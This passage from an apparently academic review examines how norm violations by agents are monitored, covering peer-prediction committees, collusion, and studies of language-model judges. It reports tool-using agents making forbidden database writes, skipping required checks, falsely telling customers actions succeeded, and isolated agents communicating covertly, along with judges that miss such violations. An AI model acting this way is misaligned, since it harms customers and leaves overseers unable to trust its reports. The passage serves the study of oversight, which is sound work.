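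The simulations show that the tokens circulate as predicted when every agent follows the threshold rule. They do not test the other part of the argument, that a self-interested agent would follow the rule, because the researchers programmed every agent to follow it.

### When nobody can prove a violation

The token mechanism assumes that a checker always recognises a violation and can prove it. Neither assumption holds for N3, the norm on courteous replies. A checker might misjudge a reply, guess instead of checking, or report a violation to suppress a post it dislikes.

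Alechina, Halpern and colleagues (2017), in *Incentivising Monitoring in Open Normative Systems*, replace the single checker with a random committee that decides by majority. They pay members by peer prediction, a method that rewards people for agreeing with others when nobody can look up the right answer. If 20% of submissions are bad, a member receives roughly these amounts in tokens:

| The member's report | The committee agrees | The committee disagrees |
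|---|---|---|
| Acceptable | 0 | −1 |
| Unacceptable | +4 | −1 |

If the other members judge correctly, a member that also checks properly earns an average of 0.2 × 4, or 0.8 tokens, per submission. One that always reports "acceptable" without checking loses 0.2. One that always reports "unacceptable" gains 0.8 on the bad submissions and loses 0.8 on the good ones, but because the exact reward is slightly below 4, it makes a small loss overall.

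A committee takes more work than a single checker. If each member is wrong 10% of the time, a committee of ten accepts about 0.015% of bad submissions. But if each check uses up a tenth of a post's value, ten checks use up all of it. Alechina and colleagues suggest starting with five members and adding five more only if fewer than four of the first five agree. This takes 5.4 members on average and lets through about 0.06% of bad submissions, slightly above their target of 0.05%.

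Committees also remove the need for deliberate violations. Even well-meaning agents misjudge some of their own posts, and these mistakes provide enough violations to keep rewarding the committees. If agents judge their own posts correctly 95% of the time, their best strategy is to post only what they believe is acceptable, as long as a bad post is worth less than about 19 times as much as a good one.

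Peer prediction rewards members for agreeing, even when they are wrong. If all members always report "acceptable", they agree without checking anything, and nobody gains by being the only one to check. Alechina and colleagues acknowledge this equilibrium but expect honest monitoring to prevail because most members want the norm enforced. That is plausible for volunteers on Wikipedia, one of their examples, but less so for software agents that have no stake in the norm. The error rates also hold only if members make independent mistakes. Copies of the same language model may well misjudge the same reply, in which case a larger committee would help little.

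### Collusion and new identities

Both mechanisms use random selection to prevent collusion. Two agents might plan for one to submit a bad post and the other to find it and collect the reward, but they cannot arrange who checks the post, and either might have to pay the reward. The 2016 paper argues that the agents would gain nothing on average from such a plan. For committees, Alechina and colleagues consider ten conspirators among 500 volunteers. The chance that two or more are on the same committee of ten is below 1.5%.

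This protection weakens as the share of conspirators grows. Agents that are supposed to be isolated may find a way to communicate, as in the incident that METR investigated, so a designer cannot assume that conspiracies will stay small.

A single agent can also do damage if it doesn't care about its own payoff. In the decentralised version, all agents keep a record of everyone's tokens, and the system stops if the records disagree, so an agent can shut it down by lying, even though it doesn't profit. The 2016 paper proposes using known protocols for reaching agreement despite liars. These work if fewer than a third of the agents are malicious, or with any number if the agents can sign their messages cryptographically. The paper doesn't prove that the rest of the mechanism withstands malicious agents.

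Identities that are easy to create are harder to deal with. New agents start without tokens, so an agent cannot spend its tokens, leave and return with a fresh supply. But this rule does not stop one owner from running many identities at once, each of which could receive the random payments. Many identities would also make it easier to get several conspirators onto a committee. The committee version gives agents another reason to change identity, because members can fall into debt and escape it by rejoining. Alechina and colleagues expect large debts to be very rare, since honest members gain tokens on average.

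The 2016 mechanism covers only norms that forbid a single action or state. It could handle N1 if the seller had to submit each refund and the record of approvals for checking. It does not cover N2, because a buyer breaks N2 by doing nothing, so there is no submission to check.

### Language-model agents that punish one another

The cost of looking for violations is separate from the cost of punishing them. *Evolution of Cooperation in LLM-Agent Societies* (Dissanayake, De Silva and colleagues, 2025) studied punishment among eight agents running on Llama 3.3 70B. The agents ate in groups of four and split the bill, so each had an incentive to order the expensive meal and let the others share its cost. After each meal, agents could punish those who had ordered it. Punishing cost the punisher 1 and the punished agent 3 or 6, except in runs where the researchers set no amounts.

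The researchers assigned each agent one of four strategies. "Moralists", for example, ordered the cheap meal and punished both agents who ordered the expensive one and agents who failed to punish. Agents could later copy a more successful agent's strategy. When a punishment cost its target 6, moralists took over the whole population in both starting mixes. When the researchers set no amounts, agents who ordered the expensive meal until they were punished came to dominate the mix in which they started as the largest group.

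The study ran six simulations of ten rounds each, so it is weak evidence about enforcement. It provides no evidence about willingness to monitor, because the prompts included the history of orders and the agents saw every violation without having to look for it. Their instructions also told them whom to punish, and a formula with a random element decided when they changed strategy. A test of the scrip mechanism would have to let agents decide whether to look at an order and make looking use up a resource, such as tokens or computing time.

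## Asking a language model whether a norm was violated

A language model can check N3, the norm on courteous replies, without a formula or a labeller. The operator writes a prompt containing the norms, the events and a question about each norm. The model replies with a verdict and usually a reason.

The prompt still has to contain the right evidence. A prompt for N3 should quote the seller's reply, because a description such as "The seller sends a curt reply" already contains most of the verdict. The prompt should also state anything the log leaves unclear, such as which account belongs to the supervisor and whether events may be missing.

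### Eighty stories about a family

For the first test of this method on sequences of events, He and colleagues generated 80 stories about two parents, Emily and Peter, and their children, Alexander (5) and Ann (7). They used a program that other researchers had built to test theory of mind, the ability to work out what others believe. Each story consists of tasks in which the characters enter and leave rooms and move objects.

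He et al. changed the program in three ways. They interleaved the characters' actions, because an agent in a shared environment would see them that way. They added random events, such as a whistling kettle, alongside the existing ringing phone. They also varied the number of tasks in a story from one to four. The stories have 6 to 30 events, and there are 20 stories for each number of tasks.

The researchers wrote ten household norms, such as a ban on entering an occupied bathroom. Three people read each story and decided for every norm whether someone had violated it, and the majority answer counted as correct. The nine annotators, all computer science students or recent graduates, agreed fairly well, with a kappa of 0.68.

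Llama 2 7B, Mixtral 8x7B and ChatGPT-4 then answered the same questions. All three models have long been superseded, so their scores don't indicate what current models can do, but the design and the pattern of errors are still instructive.

### What the prompt had to spell out

He and colleagues revised the prompt several times because the models kept getting basic facts wrong. They could not tell from the names who was the husband and who was the wife, they lost track of where people were, and they invented additional characters and events. The final prompt therefore states that:

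- Emily and Peter are married, and Alexander and Ann are their young children.
- The whole family starts in the living room, where there is also a phone.
- Nobody else is in the house.
- No norm is violated at the beginning.
- If the story does not mention an event, it did not happen.

A rule-based monitor needs much the same information. An event-calculus monitor, for example, needs a list of the fluents that hold at the start, and it treats the log as a complete record of events. But a language model gives an answer even when the operator has forgotten to supply these facts.

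In one of the paper's longer stories, the phone rings twice and nobody answers it. One norm requires the person closest to a ringing phone to pick it up. The story's events never mention Ann, so she must still be in the living room with the phone. To find Ann's violation, a model has to notice a missing action and keep track of a character whom no event mentions.

In the same story, the added facts lead to a contradiction. Another norm bans fruit and vegetables that contain citric acid from the house. The story mentions a tomato, which contains citric acid, but nobody brings it in from outside. It must have been in the house from the start, which contradicts the statement that no norm is violated at the beginning. A model that relies on this statement may answer "no violation", while a person who ignores it would answer "violation".

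### Accuracy by norm

Llama 2 gave the same answer as the annotators in 58% of cases, Mixtral in 81% and ChatGPT-4 in 86%. The results varied widely between norms.

| Norm | Type | Llama 2 | Mixtral | ChatGPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do not enter an occupied bathroom | Prohibition | 44% | 98% | 100% |
| Keep fruit and vegetables, except bananas, in the refrigerator | Obligation | 21% | 29% | 63% |
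| Wait until the staircase is free | Obligation | 93% | 90% | 96% |
| Keep sharp objects out of children's reach | Obligation | 38% | 85% | 88% |
| The person closest to a ringing phone must answer it | Obligation | 70% | 69% | 70% |
| Children must not enter crawl spaces | Prohibition, role-based | 59% | 94% | 93% |
| Do not enter a couple's bedroom without knocking | Prohibition, role-based | 95% | 96% | 94% |
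| Supervise children in the workshop | Obligation, role-based | 18% | 96% | 96% |
| Do not disturb the father in his study | Prohibition, role-based | 94% | 98% | 94% |
| No fruit or vegetables with citric acid in the house | Prohibition | 51% | 51% | 71% |

(The paper lists the citric-acid norm sixth, but its averages for each type of norm match its results only if that norm comes last, so the table uses that order.)

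The three models averaged 82% accuracy on prohibitions and 68% on obligations. They averaged 85% on role-based norms, which depend on a person's role in the family, and 68% on generic norms, which apply to everyone.

These comparisons rest on very few norms. ChatGPT-4 gave 109 wrong answers out of 800, and 77 of them were on the norms about the refrigerator, the phone and citric acid. Without the refrigerator and phone norms, its average on obligations would be 93%, slightly above its 90% on prohibitions. All three difficult norms are generic, and without them its average on generic norms would be about 95%, much the same as on role-based ones. The results therefore don't establish that obligations or generic norms are harder in general.

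### How much of the accuracy comes from saying "no"

ChatGPT-4 missed 51% of the violations that the annotators had found and wrongly flagged 4% of the compliant cases. The paper does not report the base rate of violations, but it follows from these figures. If *b* is the base rate, the share of wrong answers is:

0.51*b* + 0.04(1 − *b*)

ChatGPT-4's accuracy before rounding was 86.4%, so this share must be 13.6%. Solving for *b* gives a base rate of about 20.5%, or 164 violations among the 800 verdicts. (The rounded accuracy of 86% gives 21%.) A monitor that always answered "no violation" would have been right about 79.5% of the time.

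Llama 2's confusion matrix, the table that compares its answers with the annotators', shows that it missed 81% of violations, wrongly flagged 31.8% of compliant cases and was wrong 41.9% of the time. As a check, the same calculation with these figures gives the same base rate of 20.5%. The error rates can also be used to reconstruct approximate counts for ChatGPT-4.

| | Annotators: violation | Annotators: no violation |
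|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4: violation | 80 | 25 |
| ChatGPT-4: no violation | 84 | 611 |

These counts are derived, but they add up to exactly the number of errors implied by the accuracy. ChatGPT-4 had a recall of 49% and a precision of 76%, though its precision would be lower in a household where violations were rarer. Its kappa with the majority answer was about 0.52. A monitor that misses about half of all violations is of limited use for enforcement, although He and colleagues describe the share missed as "only 51%".

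The other two models look worse. Mixtral's accuracy was about one percentage point higher than always answering "no violation" would give, a difference of eight verdicts out of 800. Llama 2 flagged about 233 cases, of which 31 were real violations. Its precision of 13% was below the base rate, so picking the same number of cases at random would have found more violations on average.

Some of ChatGPT-4's misses may be answers of "cannot be determined", which the prompt allowed and the model often gave. The annotators had the same option but never chose it in their final answers, so He and colleagues counted the model's "cannot be determined" answers as "no". Such an answer was a miss whenever the annotators had found a violation. A working monitor could pass these cases to a person. He and colleagues do not report how many there were, so it is unclear how often ChatGPT-4 cleared someone who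 had broken a norm.

*Norm Enforcement for AI Agents* makes a similar choice. It uses gpt-5-mini to judge agents that compete in simulated markets and a fishery, scoring each agent 0 for no violation, 0.5 for uncertain and 1 for a clear violation. Only a score of 1 counts as a violation. A judge based on the stronger model GPT-5.4 agreed with gpt-5-mini on 81% to 89% of agents. Measured against GPT-5.4's judgments, gpt-5-mini flagged too few violations in every environment. Missed violations were also the main problem for the committee of three newer models in *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance*, so the tendency is not limited to the models of 2024.

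### Five explanations and no test

He et al. suggest possible explanations for several of their results but test none of these explanations, although most would be easy to test.

| Result | Suggested explanation | A possible test |
|---|---|---|
| Poor results on the refrigerator norm | It clashes with a common belief that only green vegetables belong in the refrigerator | Name the foods that the norm covers |
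| Poor results for Llama 2 on citric acid | Few websites state whether foods such as beetroot contain it | Add a list of foods that do |
| Llama 2 assumed that rooms such as the kitchen had crawl spaces | The prompt had no floor plan | Add one |
| Lower accuracy on obligations | Prohibitions are more common in the training text | Word the same norm both ways |
| Violations harder to identify than compliance | The training text has too few violations | Train a model on more of them |

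The fourth explanation, that prohibitions are easier because of their wording, is doubtful even without an experiment. "Wait until the staircase is free" is classed as an obligation, but it means the same as "do not use an occupied staircase", which has the form of the bathroom norm. ChatGPT-4 scored 96% on one norm and 100% on the other. Rewording the refrigerator norm as the prohibition "do not keep vegetables outside the refrigerator" also seems unlikely to help, because the model would still have to track every vegetable.

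Differences in how often each norm was violated could also explain much of the pattern. A model that rarely reports violations will do worst on the norms that people break most often. The phone norm may be one of these, because the characters in the printed story never answer a phone. Checking this would require the number of violations the annotators found for each norm, which the paper does not give.

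The paper also doesn't report accuracy by story length, even though the researchers generated equal groups of stories with one, two, three and four tasks. That breakdown could have shown whether detection gets worse as the trace grows, which matters for any marketplace that runs for more than 30 events. The researchers left testing a logic-based monitor on the same stories to future work. For norms about who is in which room, a short program that tracks the characters would be a hard baseline to beat.

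### Shorter stories with one norm each

In *Social Norm Reasoning in Multimodal Language Models*, Chowdhury, Debnath and Savarimuthu tested five newer models on text and pictures: GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Qwen2.5-VL, InternVL3 and Llama 4 Maverick. The stories cover five familiar norms: knocking before entering a room, not littering, keeping one's place in a line, being punctual, and offering a seat to an elderly person.

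Each norm has six versions of its story. In two, someone follows the norm and either is or isn't praised. In three, someone breaks it and receives no response, gentle advice or a scolding. In the sixth, a bystander scolds the violator and also punishes other bystanders for failing to react. A norm that requires people to punish violations is called a metanorm, and the moralists in the simulation by Dissanayake and colleagues followed one.

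GPT-4o wrote the 30 stories, each about 100 words, and turned them into four-panel comic strips. The models answered eight questions about each story and each strip. They had to name the norm and the person it applied to, and answer yes or no to questions such as whether someone had violated it and whether anyone scolded the violator. Two of the researchers set the correct answers. Two people outside the team each checked the answers for one norm and agreed on at least 95% of the questions.

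| Model | Text | Comic strips |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 98.75% | 92.5% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 97.5% | 85.4% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 92% | 76.7% |
| Average of all five models | 95.3% | 83.6% |

The lower scores on comic strips may reflect flaws in the strips as well as how well the models interpret pictures. Chowdhury and colleagues note that some strips may have shown the offer of a seat poorly, and a few could also illustrate a different norm, such as politeness. The outsiders matched the expected answers on 96% of the picture questions, which suggests most strips were clear enough, but they saw only the strips about knocking and keeping one's place in line.

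GPT-4o may also have had an advantage because it was reading its own stories. The researchers had another image generator draw the six littering strips, and GPT-4o still did best. They conclude that this rules out bias, but six strips are too few to support that conclusion. The result also doesn't show whether GPT-4o finds text that it wrote easier to understand.

A high average is again partly due to questions whose answer is usually "no". Because of how the six versions are designed, only 11 of every 36 yes-or-no questions have the answer "yes", so always answering "no" would score 69%. The effect is stronger for the question about metanorms (whether anyone punishes people who fail to punish violators). The answer is "yes" in only 5 of the 30 stories, so a model that always answered "no" would score 83% and miss all five "yes" cases.

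Many of the models got this question wrong in the stories where the answer was "yes". Across text and pictures, the median accuracy was 75% on the metanorm stories, compared with 95.8% on stories with an ordinary violation and 90.6% on stories in which people followed the norm. Chowdhury and colleagues suggest that metanorms are harder because they take several steps of reasoning. A reader has to recognise the violation and see who responded to it and who did not. An institution that monitors its own inspectors has to take the same steps, for example to find a supervisor who noticed a rude reply and did not respond to it.

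The newer test was easier in most respects, so better models may not fully explain the rise from 86% to 95% on text. Each story in the newer test had one well-known norm, and in most versions the plot was about someone breaking it. In the earlier household stories, the model had to check ten norms against up to 30 events, most of which had nothing to do with any given norm. A log from a working marketplace would be much longer, and the event that matters would rarely stand out.

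In the newer study, the models also had to name the norm themselves. They did so with accuracies above 96% on text, but norms such as not littering are common knowledge.

### The same words from different speakers

People from different places may disagree about whether a reply is rude. Weng, Alzughbi and colleagues (2025), in *Strangers in a new culture see only what they know*, tested whether GPT-4o can detect such conflicts. They wrote eight two-message dialogues, four of which contain a violation. Half of the dialogues concern power distance, the extent to which a culture accepts unequal power. The rest concern uncertainty avoidance, how strongly a culture prefers rules and stability to ambiguity.

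The researchers then varied the stated age, gender and nationality of the two speakers but left the messages unchanged. This gave 64 versions of each dialogue, for a total of 512 cases. GPT-4o had to answer in one word whether a "cross-cultural violation" had occurred.

The model flagged 92 of the 256 violations, a recall of 36%, and raised one false alarm. Its precision was therefore 98.92% (92 of 93), which the paper mislabels as specificity. Its specificity, the share of compliant cases it left unflagged, was 99.6%. Recall was 67% for power distance and 5% for uncertainty avoidance.

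The labels may account for part of this difference. In one dialogue about uncertainty avoidance, someone hesitates to pitch an idea in a meeting, and a colleague replies that it's early days and they shouldn't worry so much. The paper labels this reply a violation. In the compliant version, the colleague replies that it is okay to share an idea that isn't perfect. Many people would probably not see a violation in either reply, and the researchers did not ask people from the countries concerned to judge them.

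Disputed labels cannot explain why GPT-4o's verdicts changed with the description of the speakers, because every group received the same messages.

| Speakers | Violations flagged | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Both aged 40–59 | 30 of 64 | 47% |
| Sender 40–59, receiver 18–25 | 25 of 64 | 39% |
| Both aged 18–25 | 21 of 64 | 33% |
| Sender 18–25, receiver 40–59 | 16 of 64 | 25% |
| Both men | 30 of 64 | 47% |
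| Both women | 22 of 64 | 34% |
| One man and one woman | 40 of 128 | 31% |

Weng and colleagues assumed that neither age nor gender should affect the verdict. This assumption is easier to accept for gender than for age, since some workplaces expect people to address older colleagues differently. Still, a monitor that flags a conversation between two men more often than the same conversation between two women applies the norm unequally.

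The results for nationality are harder to interpret. GPT-4o flagged 75% of the violations when the sender was Mexican and the receiver German, but none between Indians and Mexicans. Weng and colleagues suggest that the model's training data came mostly from Europe and North America. But the researchers matched nationalities to the kind of dialogue, and Indians and Mexicans appeared together only in the dialogues about uncertainty avoidance, where GPT-4o flagged just 6 of 128 violations. This pair accounted for 32 of the 128. If the six flags had been spread at random, the chance that none fell on this pair would have been about one in six, so the absence of flags is weak evidence of bias against these nationalities.

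The researchers also ran four of the dialogues through GPT-4o 20 times each without describing the speakers. The model gave the same answer at least 19 times for each dialogue, including one for which 19 of the 20 answers were wrong. A majority vote over repeated runs would not have corrected that error.

These runs also suggest that the descriptions themselves made the model less accurate. GPT-4o flagged one dialogue about power distance in 19 of 20 runs without a description, but in only 38 of the 64 versions with one. A single dialogue is weak evidence, but an operator who wants to know whether a seller was courteous has little reason to tell the model the seller's age and gender.

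A prompt worded for one model may not suit another either. Weng and colleagues chose theirs after trying several versions on GPT-3.5, which correctly identified 93% of the dialogues with a violation and 57% of those without. With GPT-4o, the pattern reversed, and nearly all the errors were missed violations. An operator who replaces the model in a monitor should therefore measure the rates of missed violations and false alarms again, even if the prompt stays the same.

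### From detecting violations to discovering norms

Detecting violations is only one of the abilities an agent needs to follow norms. In a proposal that accompanied the household study, Savarimuthu and colleagues describe agents that use a language model for three tasks. The agent learns which norms exist in a society (norm discovery), works out which of them apply to a situation and whether someone has broken them (norm reasoning), and chooses an action that complies (norm conformance).

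One example is Rosie, a robot that looks after a child under three. The child asks for a large pair of scissors to cut paper. Rosie has some general norms but not every case they cover, so it queries a language model trained on childcare to check whether fetching the scissors would violate any. The model identifies two violations. When Rosie requests an alternative, the model suggests safety scissors, provided the child's mother agrees. Rosie then stores the more specific norms it has learned.

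Storing the norms saves time and money because the agent can handle routine cases from memory and consult the model only about new ones. But a wrong answer can also last. If the model had wrongly approved the large scissors and Rosie had stored that answer, Rosie would hand them over the next time without asking the model.

The proposal contains no experiments, and it lists several obstacles. Language models make up facts, and their answers depend on carefully written prompts. Somebody also has to translate between the model's text and the agent's actions, and data about the norms of particular cultures is expensive to collect. Savarimuthu and colleagues expected near-term progress on most of the problems with language models.

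They also suggest using a language model to oversee a whole society. It would read all the interactions, detect whether a norm is emerging, established or in decline, find conflicts between norms and propose better ones. This is a much larger task than the tests above, in which the model read one story or one exchange at a time.

Norm discovery is difficult even for recent models. *NormGym* (Li, Zhang et al., 2026) places a newcomer in a simulated community, such as a café, with an unstated norm. The 50 norms are deliberately arbitrary, so a model cannot know them from its training. Some restrict which doors or areas an agent may use, for example, and others prescribe the shape of a queue. Between 6 and 10 agents move around a grid, and a red X appears on any agent that breaks the norm.

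The newcomer has 200 steps to work out the norm. After that, it can no longer revise its belief about the norm and has to complete new tasks without violating it. The models tested included Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The best model completed the task without a violation in 55.3% of test episodes.

The models sometimes changed their behaviour after being sanctioned themselves, but they learned little from other agents' conduct or from the sanctions those agents received, which is the evidence Savarimuthu and colleagues had suggested using. Learning from other agents' sanctions is the more important ability for a monitor, which watches the community from outside and is never sanctioned itself.

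## How language-model judges do on records of tool-using agents

A tool-using agent leaves a longer record than the household stories and two-message dialogues. In this record, messages to a customer alternate with tool calls that read or change a database. A language-model judge has to work out from it whether the agent made only the changes the policy permits.

*When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (Im, 2026) compares a language-model judge with three other ways of scoring records of tool-using agents. The agents handled requests from simulated customers on τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench, where they could change an airline's or a shop's database under a written policy. Im ran each of 90 tasks 24 times, using two models (GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini) with and without added safeguards. This gave 2,160 episodes, each covering one customer's request from start to finish.

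### One forbidden cancellation

In one episode, a customer asks an airline agent to cancel a reservation. The policy forbids this cancellation, but the agent cancels the reservation, and the conversation ends politely.

| Evaluator | What it receives | Verdict on the cancellation |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark scoring | The correct final state of the database and the actions the task requires | Fail, because the database is in the wrong state |
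| Judge | The conversation, the tool calls and their results | Pass |
| Judge with policy | The same record and the full policy | Not reported |
| Write rule | Whether the task calls for a write (a change to the database) and whether one occurred | Fail, because the task did not call for a write |

The write rule, which Im calls the boundary evaluator, uses no language model. It marks an episode as failed if the agent makes a write the task does not call for or omits one the task calls for.

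The paper reports the policy-aware judge's verdicts on similar cases, but not on this cancellation. Two people labelled a sample of 120 episodes, of which 11 contained a forbidden write. Benchmark scoring and the write rule marked all 11 as failures. The judge, which ran on GPT-4.1 mini, passed all 11 episodes, with or without the policy.

The judge's input left out parts of long tool results and conversations, so it might have missed the decisive evidence. Im repeated the test with complete records. The judge then passed 10 of the 11, and the judge with the policy still passed all 11.

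### Why a consistent judge can be wrong

Im ran the judge twice on every episode, and it gave the same verdict both times in 98.2% of them. But it agreed with benchmark scoring on only 56.2%. The paper's totals give these counts:

| | Benchmark: pass | Benchmark: fail |
|---|---|---|
| Judge: pass | 1,136 | 929 |
| Judge: fail | 17 | 78 |

The judge did only slightly better than one that passed every episode, which would have agreed with the benchmark on 1,153 episodes, or 53.4%. The actual judge's kappa was about 0.07.

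Running a judge twice reveals only its random errors. A judge that accepts a polite ending as proof of success will probably do so both times, and a judge that passed everything would give the same verdict twice on every episode. This judge passed about 95% of episodes, so two random verdicts at that rate would match about 90% of the time.

Benchmark scoring makes mistakes too, so a judge that disagrees with it may still be right. Human labels help show which is correct. Im weighted the 120 labelled episodes to represent all 2,160. Benchmark scoring agreed with the annotators about whether the agent had handled the task correctly on 81.8% of episodes, while the judge agreed with them on 58.4%. The judge wrongly passed 39.9% of all episodes and wrongly failed 1.8%. A majority vote over more runs would leave most of these errors in place.

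### Stronger judges and the policy text

Im also tested two stronger judges on the complete records of the labelled episodes. The last column counts errors on the 55 episodes that the annotators considered correct in every respect.

| Judge | Policy included | Forbidden writes passed (of 11) | Correct episodes failed (of 55) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | No | 10 | 1 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | Yes | 11 | 0 |
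| GPT-4.1 | No | 9 | 4 |
| GPT-4.1 | Yes | 10 | 3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | No | 6 | 11 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Yes | 0 | 40 |

The policy made little difference to the two weaker models. It made GPT-5.6 Sol much stricter, and Sol caught all 11 forbidden writes, but a judge that failed every episode would have caught them too. With the policy, Sol's agreement with the annotators on task correctness fell from 73.7% to 58.0%. That is about as low as the small judge's agreement, though the small judge mostly erred by being too lenient.

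Sol did fairly well without the policy. The annotators found 53 episodes in which the agent made the wrong decision about a write, including failing to make a required one. Sol caught 34 of these, and the write rule caught 24. In most of the episodes the rule missed, the agent made an expected write with the wrong content or at the wrong time. For example, the rule would pass an agent that moved a customer to the wrong flight, because the task called for a flight change and the agent made one. But Sol also wrongly flagged 11 correct episodes, compared with 2 for the rule, and the difference in their overall agreement with the annotators was not statistically significant.

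### What the write rule is told

The write rule's score is inflated because the rule uses part of the answer. Im defines a forbidden write as one that the annotators judged wrong and that is not on the benchmark's list of correct actions. The rule checks that same list, so it could not have missed any of the 11. The judges still missed violations, but the rule's perfect score on these cases does not show that it is a good monitor.

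A working airline would have to supply this information itself. Im suggests that it specify for each type of request whether a write should occur. That might work for questions about baggage, which never require a write, but a cancellation request may or may not require one, depending on details such as the fare and the timing. To decide, the airline would need to apply its cancellation policy to each booking, which is most of the work a monitor is meant to do.

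The evidence on forbidden writes is also limited. Sol passed 6 of the 11 cases, which would be compatible with a true pass rate anywhere from about 23% to 83% even if the cases were independent. The study is a preprint by a single author, who did the annotation with one colleague. All the judges came from one company, and only the smallest scored all 2,160 episodes. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini were also the agents, so some of the leniency could come from models judging records of their own behaviour, which the study does not test.

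### No evaluator beat "always compliant"

The annotators also labelled whether the agent had complied with the policy. Always answering "compliant" would have matched their weighted labels on 68.8% of episodes. The four evaluators in Im's main test did worse, matching on 59.5% to 67.2%. GPT-5.6 Sol matched on 59.9% without the policy and 46.0% with it.

Part of the problem is that each evaluator gives only one verdict per episode. An agent that follows the policy but books the wrong seat has complied and still failed the task, so a single verdict cannot match both labels. The annotators also often disagreed about compliance (kappa of about 0.3), so these scores do not show which evaluator judges it best.

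Im proposes turning each clause of the policy into a separate check on individual events. Some tools already split up the rules. For example, AgentPex, which Sharma, Barke and Zorn describe in *Willful Disobedience*, extracts rules from an agent's instructions and evaluates the agent's trace against them.

### When the judge reads a shortened record

Some of Im's episodes also used a language model as a gate, which checks a write before the agent makes it. Without gates, agents made a write that the task did not call for in 60 of 540 episodes (11.1%). All but two of these episodes were in the airline tasks, many of which include a request that the agent should refuse. The gates did not significantly reduce this rate.

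One cause may be that the gate received incomplete evidence. The software passed on only the first 800 characters of each message. In one shop episode, an agent tried to make a permitted change to an order whose status appeared at character 950 of a tool result. The gate rejected the change five times, mostly because it could not confirm the status, and the system then blocked the write. In another episode, the software dropped the messages in which the customer had proved their identity, so the gate rejected the requests for lack of authentication and the agent gave up.

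In both cases, the gate treated missing evidence as evidence of a violation. Im confirmed this fault only in the episodes the paper traces step by step, so how much it contributed to the overall result is unknown.

### The right result without the required check

An agent can break a policy without leaving anything wrong in the database. Suppose the marketplace requires sellers to look up the supervisor's approval before paying a large refund. A seller skips the lookup and pays, but the supervisor had already approved the refund. The seller complied with N1 but broke the norm requiring the lookup.

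In *Near-Miss*, Rabinovich, Boaz and colleagues (2026) found hidden violations in 8% to 17% of state-changing calls in the airline tasks of τ²-bench, according to Im, even though the final state of the database was correct. Neither benchmark scoring nor the write rule can detect these violations, because both check only what the agent did to the database.

*PolicyGuide* (2026) applies a similar measure to later agents. It examines tasks that an agent completed correctly and counts the successful changes the agent made without first doing a required lookup. A standard agent skipped a required lookup in 25.4% of its changes in the airline tasks and 47.6% in the shop tasks. With the paper's own system, which guides the agent through the whole workflow, these rates fell to 15.6% and 34.7%. The rates depend on which lookups the test requires, so a high rate could partly reflect requirements stricter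 than the policy.

The tool log normally records both lookups and changes, so a rule-based monitor can check whether a lookup came before a change. This doesn't require a judge, provided somebody has listed the required lookups.

### Confident endings

Agents also report actions that they never completed. For example, an agent may tell a customer that a refund has gone through when the database contains no refund. Advani (2026) calls this "false success" in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*. It is not always a policy violation, but a monitor that relies on the agent's report will miss the violation of any norm that required the refund.

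Advani analysed 9,876 τ²-bench records from eight model families. The agents failed in 1,730 of them and falsely claimed success in 616 of those failures. Five judge models examined a sample of about 300 records with five different prompts. One prompt left out the agent's closing message, and another listed five criteria for the judge to check. A further test gave the judges the full task specification.

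The study measures performance with AUROC, the probability that a judge rates a randomly chosen record with a false success as more suspicious than a randomly chosen record with a real one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. No combination of judge and prompt scored above 0.65, so even the best one ranked about a third of such pairs wrongly.

The judges relied too much on how the agent described its work. Records with confident phrases such as "successfully updated" scored 0.27 to 0.36 points higher for completion on a scale from 0 to 1, regardless of what had happened. This could also explain why the judge in Im's study passed a polite conversation that included a forbidden cancellation, although that study did not test the explanation.

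A much simpler detector did better. It weights words and pairs of words by how strongly they predict a false success, and it reached an AUROC of 0.83 on tasks that were not in its training data. The comparison favours the detector, because it was trained on labelled records from the same benchmark and the judges were not. The labels also came partly from phrases in the closing message. But when Advani removed the 30 most important of these words from the detector's input, its AUROC fell by only 0.001 in a test on randomly chosen records.

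A second benchmark, AppWorld, avoids the problem with labels. Its agents use apps for tasks such as email and payments, and record success or failure in a database field. The test compared false claims of success with failures the agent reported honestly. The judges scored at most 0.54, while the simple detector scored 0.95 using only the sequence of calls. Advani recommends using such detectors to choose which records to examine more closely.

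### Where judges did well

Judges did much better on *CompliBench* (Yang, Yao and colleagues, 2026), which tests them on customer-service conversations for an airline, a healthcare provider and an insurer. The 318 conversations average 16.6 turns and 3.7 violations. The researchers replaced some of the simulated agent's guidelines with incompatible ones, so they knew which replies should break the originals. The judge received the original guidelines and had to say, for each reply, which guideline applied and whether the agent had broken it.

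| Judge | Violating replies flagged | Conversations with every reply right |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 91–95% | 49–57% |
| GPT-5 | 78–84% | 28–47% |
| GPT-4o | 51–57% | 11–18% |
| Qwen3-8B | 26–32% | 1–2% |
| Qwen3-8B after training on the task | 87–89% | 39–51% |

(The ranges cover the three industries.)

On compliant replies, Gemini 3 Pro gave the right verdict and named the right guideline 88% to 92% of the time. Its false-alarm rate was therefore at most about 12%, so it did not achieve its high recall by flagging everything.

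The last column of the table understates how well the judges do for many purposes. If a judge assesses 95% of replies correctly and its errors are independent, it will assess all 17 replies in a conversation correctly only about 42% of the time. An operator needs this stricter measure to certify whole conversations, but needs recall and a false-alarm rate to find violations.

The researchers required every violation to be visible in the text and asked for a verdict on each reply instead of one for the whole record, which probably made the test easier than reading tool logs. Other choices made it harder, such as selecting altered guidelines whose violations another model had failed to detect. Some of the resulting replies may have actually followed the guidelines, in which case the judge lost points for a correct verdict.

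Yang and colleagues reviewed 256 violations that GPT-5 had missed. In 70% of them, it had matched the reply to the wrong guideline or stage of the conversation. In others, it accepted replies that were only similar to what the guideline required, such as continuing the conversation when the agent should have transferred the customer to a person. GPT-5 was also sometimes too strict and flagged compliant replies, for example for paraphrasing when the guideline didn't require exact wording.

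Despite these errors, training helped the small Qwen model. Yang and colleagues trained it on 1,400 airline examples with reasoning written by GPT-5. It then flagged more violations than GPT-5 in all three industries, including the two it had not been trained on.

### A committee of recent models

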